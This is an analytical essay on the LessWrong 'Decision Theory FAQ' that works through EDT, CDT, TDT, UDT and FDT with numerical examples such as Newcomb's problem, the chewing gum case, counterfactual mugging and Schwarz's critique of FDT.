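EDT also has the awkward consequence that an agent would pay not to learn what is in B. If someone revealed the contents, she would take both boxes whatever B held, and a good predictor would have foreseen that. With the textbook's 95% accurate predictor, she expects £51,000 if she looks and £950,000 if she takes only B without looking, so she would pay £100,000 to someone who threatened to reveal the contents if that kept her from finding out.

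### Chewing gum, soda and the tickle defence

Defenders of CDT have answered with cases in which EDT seems to go wrong. lukeprog and crazy88 quote one from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). A first study finds that 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of everyone else. A second study traces this to a gene, CGTA, which makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew gum. The gum itself protects them:

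| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chew | 89% die | 8% die |
| Don't chew | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers a CDT agent's risk whether or not she has the gene, so she chews. If she thinks she is equally likely to have the gene or lack it, she estimates her risk at 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she doesn't.

The EDT agent's answer depends on how common the gene is in each group, which the FAQ does not give. Nor can the reader work it out from the first study. Any mixture of chewers must have a death rate between 8% and 89%, so it cannot be 90%, and any mixture of non-chewers must have one between 11% and 99%, so it cannot be 10%. The example needs figures of its own. Suppose that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene:

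- Chewing: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%
- Not chewing: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

An EDT agent would give up gum, although giving it up can only hurt her. She would do so even if the correlation were much weaker. If 10% of non-chewers had the gene, she would stop chewing once more than about 14.6% of chewers had it.

The case has a real precedent from the 1950s, when tobacco companies suggested that smokers got more cancer because smoking and cancer had a common genetic cause. The companies assumed that people who believed this would go on smoking, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that believers who followed EDT should have quit anyway.

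The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against such cases in 1981 with an argument now known as the tickle defence. A gene presumably makes people chew by giving them a craving, and the agent can feel whether she has one. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they chew. If she has the craving, chewing then gives her no further evidence that she has the gene. Her risk is 80.9% if she chews and 90.2% if she doesn't, so under EDT she chews.

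lukeprog and crazy88 see two limits to this defence. Jordan Howard Sobel showed in 1994 that it does not make EDT and CDT agree in every case, as Eells had hoped. It also leads to two-boxing in some versions of Newcomb's problem, because if Omega predicts from an inclination that the player can notice in herself, her choice tells her nothing further about box B. From this the FAQ concludes that EDT must "lose" either on the medical cases or on Newcomb's problem itself. That goes too far. If Omega knows more about the player than she can learn by introspection, her choice is still evidence, and she can accept the tickle defence for gum while one-boxing.

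Newcomb's soda, also Yudkowsky's, blocks the defence by making the craving unconscious. Experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. The "chocolate soda" produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" produces one for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1 million, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

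An EDT agent values chocolate ice cream at 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and vanilla at 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000, so she eats chocolate. A CDT agent puts the chance that she drank the chocolate soda at one half whichever flavour she eats. She therefore values chocolate at $500,000 and vanilla at $501,000, and eats vanilla. The CDT agent's figures are the same in Newcomb's problem, but here Muehlhauser and crazy88 consider the EDT agent the one who "loses".

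She may not be right to trust the 90% figure. The earlier subjects presumably followed their cravings, while she is following a calculation that would give the same result whichever soda she drank. If she knows this, her choice is no evidence of which soda she drank, and EDT favours vanilla too. The objection to EDT therefore works only against an agent who treats herself as a typical subject.

### The psychopath button

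CDT has trouble when the best act depends on what the agent expects herself to do. The FAQ's first example is Nick Bostrom's meta-Newcomb problem. Omega may fill box B before or after the player chooses, and a second predictor, Meta-Omega, tells her that either she will two-box and Omega will move afterwards, or she will one-box and Omega has already moved. Under CDT, a player who expects to two-box should one-box, and one who expects to one-box should two-box. lukeprog and crazy88 do not count this against CDT, because the problem does not specify what the player expects.

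In Andy Egan's psychopath button case (2007), Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press, and fairly sure that he isn't one. Egan gives no numbers, so suppose that not pressing is worth 0 to Paul, pressing and surviving is worth 10, and dying is worth −100. If he puts his chance of being a psychopath at 5%, pressing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 under CDT, so he should press. EDT instead uses the probability that someone who presses is a psychopath. If that is 95%, pressing is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so an EDT agent doesn't press. Many people agree that Paul shouldn't press.

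Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) replied that Paul should not act on his first calculation. The FAQ cites them without explaining their reply. As Paul leans towards pressing the button, he gains evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he puts the chance above 1/11 (about 9%), CDT favours not pressing. But if he then decides not to press, his estimate drops and CDT favours pressing again. Arntzenius and Joyce propose that he keep deliberating until his estimate settles at 1/11, where both acts have the same expected utility.

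A reader of the draft section, *Decision theory and "winning"*, proposed a shortcut in which Paul first imagines a button that kills every psychopath except the person who presses it. He would obviously press it, which is strong evidence that he is a psychopath, and CDT then favours not pressing the real button. The strength of that evidence is debatable, but the suggestion shares with Joyce's reply the idea that Paul must use what he knows about himself before he acts.

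These replies weaken Egan's case but don't refute it. When the two acts tie, CDT permits Paul to press the button, and someone who presses it will still very probably die. lukeprog and crazy88 report that opinion is divided, which seems right.

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory (2011) is meant to give the right answer in both the chewing gum and psychopath button problems. It uses EDT's conditional probabilities but scores each outcome by how it compares with what the agent could have had in the same state. Chewing always scores better than not chewing. In Paul's case, if the benchmark is the other act and 1% of people who don't press are psychopaths, pressing scores 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5 and not pressing scores 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9, so he doesn't press. But in Newcomb's problem two-boxing is always $1,000 above the benchmark, so the theory recommends it, which one-boxers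 will not accept. Rachael Briggs has argued that the theory has other faults, which Wedgwood denies.

### What counts as winning

lukeprog and crazy88 remark that "many (and perhaps the majority of)" decision theorists favour CDT. Survey evidence supports them. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, the one available when they were writing, 31.4% of faculty accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 21.3% towards one-boxing, according to the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. For the 2020 survey, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one among 1,071 respondents. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The two surveys used different populations and methods, so these figures do not show a trend.

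The gap is much wider among specialists. Another LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered would take both boxes and 21% would take one. The sample is small, and two-boxing is not quite the same as accepting CDT, since benchmark theorists also two-box. Still, the FAQ's "perhaps" now looks cautious. The post's writer calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong" and ranks other fields by how much more they leaned towards one-boxing, which the writer counts as doing better.

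That ranking takes for granted an old challenge to CDT: "Why ain'cha rich?" If two-boxers are so rational, why do they end up with $1,000? The FAQ quotes Joyce's 1999 answer, in which a two-boxer called Rachel explains that she isn't rich because Omega thought she was the kind of person who would take the extra $1,000, so she never had a chance at the million. Irene, who one-boxed, was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Rachel can envy Irene's options without thinking that Irene chose well. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly points out that people in business class are richer than people in economy, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich.

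Joyce's answer also allows for planning ahead. If Rachel could turn herself into a one-boxer before Omega made its prediction, and thought this would affect the prediction, CDT would favour doing so. In the comments on the draft, crazy88 explained that choosing what kind of agent to be and choosing which boxes to take are separate decisions, and that the first can no longer be made by the time Rachel faces the second.

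lukeprog and crazy88 add an analogy with the gum. Non-chewers live longer on average, so a non-chewer could ask a chewer, "if you're so smart, why aren't you healthy?" The chewer would rightly reply that the non-chewer has better genes, not better judgement. The two-boxer says the same about Omega's million.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price (2012), whom the FAQ quotes last, were not persuaded. They argued that if everyone knows in advance that the strategy that is irrational under CDT does better on average, then it is rational to follow that strategy. As it stands, this argument also implies that it is rational not to chew gum in the chewing gum problem, since everyone can know in advance that people who don't chew do better on average. Ahmed and Price therefore need something like the tickle defence to explain why an informed agent may chew.

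In *Success-First Decision Theories*, the philosopher Preston Greene (2018) frames the dispute more usefully. He compares decision theorists to pharmacologists, who test a treatment by varying it and holding everything else fixed. If we vary the act and hold Omega's prediction fixed, two-boxing always yields $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's decision theory, the prediction changes with it, and theories that favour one-boxing make their followers rich. Greene thinks that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem are disagreeing about whether to test acts or decision theories. He does not think that this vindicates EDT, whose followers, like CDT's, end up poor if both boxes are transparent.

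The same distinction clears up the FAQ's use of "lose". The table below compares people first by what they chose and then by the theory they follow. It assumes that Omega predicts perfectly, that sodas are assigned at random, that half of each theory's followers have the gene, and that EDT agents take the published statistics at face value.

| | Average result by choice | Average result by theory |
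|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box $1,000,000, two boxes $1,000 | EDT $1,000,000, CDT $1,000 |
| Newcomb's soda | Chocolate $900,000, vanilla $101,000 | EDT $500,000, CDT $501,000 |
| Chewing gum | No gum 19.8% die, gum 80.9% die | EDT 55% die, CDT 48.5% die |

The "Decision Theory FAQ" says that CDT loses on Newcomb's problem and that EDT loses on the soda and gum problems. These verdicts cannot be based on the middle column, where the choices an EDT agent makes do better in all three problems. In the comments, crazy88 acknowledged that average results by choice were the wrong measure, because they would make it rational to avoid gum. The right-hand column matches all three verdicts, but the FAQ never states the standard that column uses.

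The gum analogy is open to attack because Omega's prediction depends on how a person makes decisions, while her genes do not. A two-boxer can reply that Rachel, standing in front of the boxes, is choosing an act and not a theory, and that it is too late for her to become a different kind of decision-maker. The reply is coherent, but it assumes that acts are the right thing to evaluate, which a one-boxer will not accept.

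The section on winning gives a fair account of why people two-box. It quotes Joyce's argument at length and corrects the common impression that CDT's defenders don't care about results. In the comments, crazy88 patiently defended CDT against a charge of inconsistency, pointing out that a CDT agent can be certain she will never get $1,001,000 and still prefer $1,000 to nothing.

The FAQ as a whole is less even-handed. crazy88 conceded that the rest of it presumes that a decision theory should win. Readers learn early in the eleventh answer that CDT agents "lose" on Newcomb's problem, but Joyce's reply comes only at the end, after TDT has been presented as "a step in the right direction" for those who want to win. Ahmed and Price's objection to Joyce then closes the discussion. A student who wants to consider two-boxing fairly would do well to read the section on winning straight after Newcomb's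 problem, and to add the argument about the friend who has seen inside the box.

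## Timeless decision theory, and the updateless theory the FAQ leaves out

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, but in some cases an agent does badly by following either one. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 quote from a 1984 book by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's car breaks down in the desert. The only other driver nearby will take him home if she believes he will reward her on arrival. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does what will be worse for himself. Paying her once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't do it, and because she can tell, she leaves him in the desert.

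Suppose rescue is worth $1 million to him and the reward is $1,000. A man who would pay ends up $999,000 better off than one who wouldn't. But an EDT or CDT agent who somehow got home would keep the $1,000, because paying it could neither cause his rescue nor be evidence of it.

The transparent Newcomb problem, one version of which the FAQ credits to Gary Drescher (2006), works in a similar way. The player can see into both boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and Omega has put $1 million in box B only if it predicted that she would take B alone on seeing it full. EDT and CDT agents would take both boxes, since they can see what is there. Omega foresees this, so they find B empty and leave with $1,000. An agent who would take only B when it is full gets the million. She could still take both boxes if B were empty, because in this version Omega predicts only her response to a full B.

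### A node for the computation

lukeprog and crazy88 introduce timeless decision theory (TDT) with two perfect replicas of a person, who face the same decision in identical rooms. Each should choose as if deciding for both. The FAQ mentions the diagrams behind this idea but doesn't draw them. Yudkowsky starts from causal graphs, in which nodes stand for facts and arrows for causal influence. In an ordinary graph, if you know the complete physical state of two separate devices, seeing what one does tells you nothing more about the other.

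Yudkowsky's counterexample has one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor but haven't done the multiplication, and you know only that the answer is 669,186 or 669,168. You give each display a 50% chance of showing 669,186. If the displays were independent, the chance of both showing it would be 25%, but it is 50% because they will match. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

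TDT treats a decision in the same way. In Newcomb's problem the procedure is:

1. Draw the ordinary causal graph. Omega's prediction determines what is in B, and the contents of B and the player's act together determine her winnings.
2. Add a node for the output of the computation that produces her decision, with arrows to her act and to Omega's prediction.
3. Suppose each possible output in turn and follow the arrows. If the output is "one box", Omega has predicted this, B is full and she gets $1,000,000. If it is "both boxes", B is empty and she gets $1,000.
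4. Choose the output with the highest expected utility, which is "one box".

A CDT agent imagines changing her act while the prediction stays the same. Yudkowsky objects that this is an impossible world, in which the same computation gives one answer in Omega's model and another in the agent's head. A TDT agent also has to imagine impossible worlds, because she considers several outputs of a deterministic computation that can have only one. Yudkowsky's defence is that the agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible.

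Omega could predict the player's choice using shortcuts instead of running an exact copy of the player, just as the young Gauss could sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. If the prediction is only probably right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the computation to the prediction and attaches a probability to the arrow. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc and that such graphs are not obviously suited to uncertainty about mathematics.

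The FAQ doesn't state TDT formally, explaining that this would take a substantial document of its own, and refers readers to Yudkowsky's paper for more detail. That paper gives only the core procedure, because Yudkowsky postpones the full algorithm in order to add further steps. The FAQ also cites "Altair, 2013", apparently an earlier version of Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023), which likewise starts from Bayesian networks.

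On the chewing gum problem, the FAQ gets the verdict right but oversimplifies the reason. It says there is no "replica" of the agent, so TDT agrees with CDT that she should chew. In Yudkowsky's analysis, other carriers of the gene may well be running the same computation as her. The gene affects which computation a person runs, but not what that computation outputs. If its output were "don't chew", all the carriers would avoid gum but still have the gene, and more of them would die.

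### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

TDT also changes the answer to the prisoner's dilemma. In the FAQ's version, two prisoners must each decide, without communicating, whether to confess to a bank robbery. The table gives the first prisoner's sentence:

| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | 10 years | 1 year |
| Stay silent | 25 years | 2 years |

A CDT agent confesses, because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does. An EDT agent asks how likely her partner is to choose as she does. If that chance is *q* whichever way she chooses, her expected sentences are:

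- Staying silent: 2*q* + 25(1 − *q*) = 25 − 23*q* years
- Confessing: 10*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 9*q* years

Silence is better when 32*q* is more than 24, that is, when *q* exceeds 75%. At 80%, she expects 6.6 years if she stays silent and 8.2 if she confesses.

A TDT agent who knows that her partner is a copy of her stays silent, because each of them will then serve two years instead of ten. She confesses if their choices are correlated only because of some shared background and their decisions don't come from the same or a similar computation. If her partner is a copy with probability *r* and otherwise a CDT agent, who will confess regardless, she will serve 25 − 23*r* years on average if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. She therefore stays silent if *r* is above 15/23, or about 65%.

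lukeprog and crazy88 compare this reasoning to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", in which people who know that they all reason alike cooperate because they expect to reach the same conclusion. They also report that most decision theorists and game theorists think confessing is rational.

The FAQ never applies TDT to the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes, although it has just used both problems to show what is wrong with EDT and CDT. Both can be solved with a rule from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009). If an agent already knows something that depends on her output, she works out what it would have been if her output had been different. The hitchhiker who has reached home therefore pays, because he reasons that if his output were "don't pay", the driver would have seen this and left him in the desert. By the same reasoning, a player who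 sees $1 million in a transparent box B takes only B.

### A coin that has already landed

A TDT agent still does badly in counterfactual mugging, a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, which is perfectly honest, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails.

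Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. Had she heard about the game in advance, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused, but she hears about it only after losing the toss. Paying now gets her nothing, and Nesov stipulates that she will never meet Omega again.

EDT, CDT and TDT agents all refuse. The rule that makes a TDT agent pay the driver does not make her pay here, because the coin's result does not depend on her decision. She takes it as given that the coin landed tails, and the $10,000 was available only on heads.

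The FAQ gives the same verdict but misstates the reason, saying that the agent "knows that the coin came up heads". This should be "tails", because in the FAQ's version Omega asks for money only when the coin lands tails. The error may come from Wei Dai's version of the case, in which Omega asks when it lands heads.

lukeprog and crazy88 leave open whether refusing is a mistake. They find it intuitive, but note that agents who would pay tend to do better, and conclude that TDT needs "further work" if it is to win in every case. Much of that work was already available. Timelines Wiki dates Nesov's case to 19 March 2009 and Dai's answer to 13 August, more than three years before the FAQ appeared.

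### Choosing a policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S receives a string of data containing all the AI's memories and observations, and must return an output. One or more programs represent the world and call S at various points. S computes how those programs would run for each possible output, weights the results by the probabilities it started with, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. No observation makes S set a world's probability to zero.

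Dai writes counterfactual mugging as a short program in which the AI starts with $100. If S would pay, the AI ends up with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If S would refuse, it ends up with $100 in both. Paying is better by $4,950 on average, and the calculation is the same before the toss and after the AI is asked for the money.

An updateless agent can still use evidence. In Dai's second example, someone draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white balls, and the AI predicts the colour of each. If the first ball is red, the AI's next answer affects its score only in the runs that began with a red ball. In those runs four of the remaining nine balls are red, so its best answer is a 4/9 probability of red, the same answer an agent who updates would give. The two methods differ when an answer in one situation also affects what happens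 in another, as it does when Omega predicts it.

Dai's original version chose the best output for each observation separately, which can fail when copies need to coordinate. Suppose that two copies, one told "1" and the other "2", win a prize only if they name different letters. Neither copy can find its best letter without knowing what the other will say. Dai's 2010 revision chooses a complete policy, such as "A if told 1, B if told 2". McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines it as follows:

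EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *f* is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, *E* is a way the world programs might run, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is the utility of *E*. The agent finds the policy with the highest total before she looks at her input, then gives the output that the policy assigns to that input. This is what people now usually mean by updateless decision theory (UDT).

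| | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Hitchhiker, once home | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Transparent boxes, B full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

EDT and CDT agents would agree to pay Omega if someone asked them before the toss. LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency and warns that it gives an AI a reason to modify itself, which is risky. A UDT agent has no such reason in this case, since she already acts on the policy she would have chosen in advance.

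### What UDT leaves open

Which policy looks best from a prior standpoint depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and otherwise play Omega's game. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so she should pay only if *p* is below about 33%. Another commenter got 9/29, or 31%, using a fee of $1,000 instead of $100.

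One reply was that Omega has appeared and No-mega hasn't. A UDT agent can't use this to change her prior, though she may have thought No-mega much less likely from the start. It is harder to settle how far back the prior should go. If her creator built her after the coin toss and included the result in her prior, she would refuse to pay. Dai's original description takes the algorithm's starting probabilities as given.

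Dai also left open how S should handle uncertainty about mathematics, and assumed that a "mathematical intuition" subroutine would do it. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and pays out only if the digit is even. Before doing the arithmetic, the agent may think even and odd equally likely, so paying looks worthwhile. Once she has calculated that the digit is odd, the world in which she wins is contradictory. To be updateless here, she would have to ignore her own arithmetic, and it isn't clear how much of it she could ignore and still be able to reason.

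In the "agent simulates predictor" problem, too much computing power hurts the agent. She plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor simple enough for her to simulate. She works out what it predicted, treats the contents of box B as known, and takes both boxes. But the predictor can foresee this reasoning, so it leaves B empty. An agent who could not run the simulation might have left with $1 million. Ignoring the simulation's result would be a good policy, but a UDT agent who deduces the prediction while comparing policies may conclude that no policy affects it.

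### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the approach for academic philosophers in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An FDT agent considers what would happen if the mathematical function behind her decision gave each possible answer. Like a UDT agent, she takes only box B even when it is transparent and she can see that it is full. She also refuses to pay blackmailers who would not have blackmailed someone they expected to refuse.

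In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published his referee report on the paper. He had recommended major revisions, but the journal's editors rejected the paper. In one of his examples, a blackmailer will ruin someone unless she pays $1. Schwarz calls refusing to pay "insane", because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He accepts that this intuition won't persuade anyone who doesn't share it.

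The example requires a more accurate blackmailer than it seems to. Suppose that ruin would cost her $100,000, and that the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers equally often. If he is wrong 1% of the time, refusing costs her $1,000 on average and paying costs 99 cents, so an FDT agent pays. She refuses only if his error rate is below about 1 in 100,000. Schwarz does specify an "extremely reliable" blackmailer. His objection still applies to the rare refuser whom the blackmailer misjudges, although the policy that ruins her almost always protects people who follow it.

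A commenter on the report argued that if the blackmailer is never wrong, an FDT agent never faces the choice, and that if he is occasionally wrong, FDT agents still do better on average. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he thinks it is fairer to put agents in a wide range of situations, however those situations arose, and see who does better. CDT agents usually do better on that test. Greene found a similar disagreement in Newcomb's problem, over whether to test acts or decision theories.

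A LessWrong user, dxu, replied that someone facing blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the real threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That answer is strong if the blackmailer is simply a good judge of character, but weaker if the prediction is a detailed simulation, since the simulated person would be just as sure.

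Schwarz's procreation case is harder to answer by appealing to average outcomes. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent in the same position. Following the policy makes him miserable, while its benefit to him came from his father's choice.

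Schwarz also thinks that changing what agents value could bring most of the practical benefits. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in also deters blackmailers. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's sentence stays silent in the prisoner's dilemma. The hitchhiker would benefit too if he valued keeping his word, but this would not resolve Parfit's case as stated, because the man in it cares only about himself.

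The most serious objection is mathematical. To evaluate an option, an FDT agent must suppose that a function gives an answer it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, so "if FDT recommended two-boxing, B would be empty" and "if FDT recommended two-boxing, B would contain $1 million" would both be true. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has also complained about a lack of rigour. The replies to Schwarz defend FDT's verdicts but don't supply the missing account, and without it, it is hard to say what FDT recommends outside simple cases such as exact copies.

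Dai has also become less confident. In a 2023 post, he argued that UDT shows decision theory to be more puzzling than people had realized, and he was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. One puzzle is that TDT and UDT agents can lose to CDT agents in a mixed population. Suppose that 90% of prisoners follow TDT and 10% follow CDT, that pairs form at random, and that nobody can tell who is who. Under the FAQ's prison sentences, the TDT agents stay silent and serve 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 25 = 4.3 years on average. The CDT agents confess and serve 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. The TDT agents can't improve on this by confessing, because their copies would confess too and they would all serve ten years.

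*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, continued the argument by defending FDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more conciliatory. It recommends the same choices but explains them as something like cooperating with one's past self, without changing decision theory itself. This explanation suits the hitchhiker, who promised to pay. It fits counterfactual mugging less well, because the agent had never heard of the game before the toss and so made no promise to keep.
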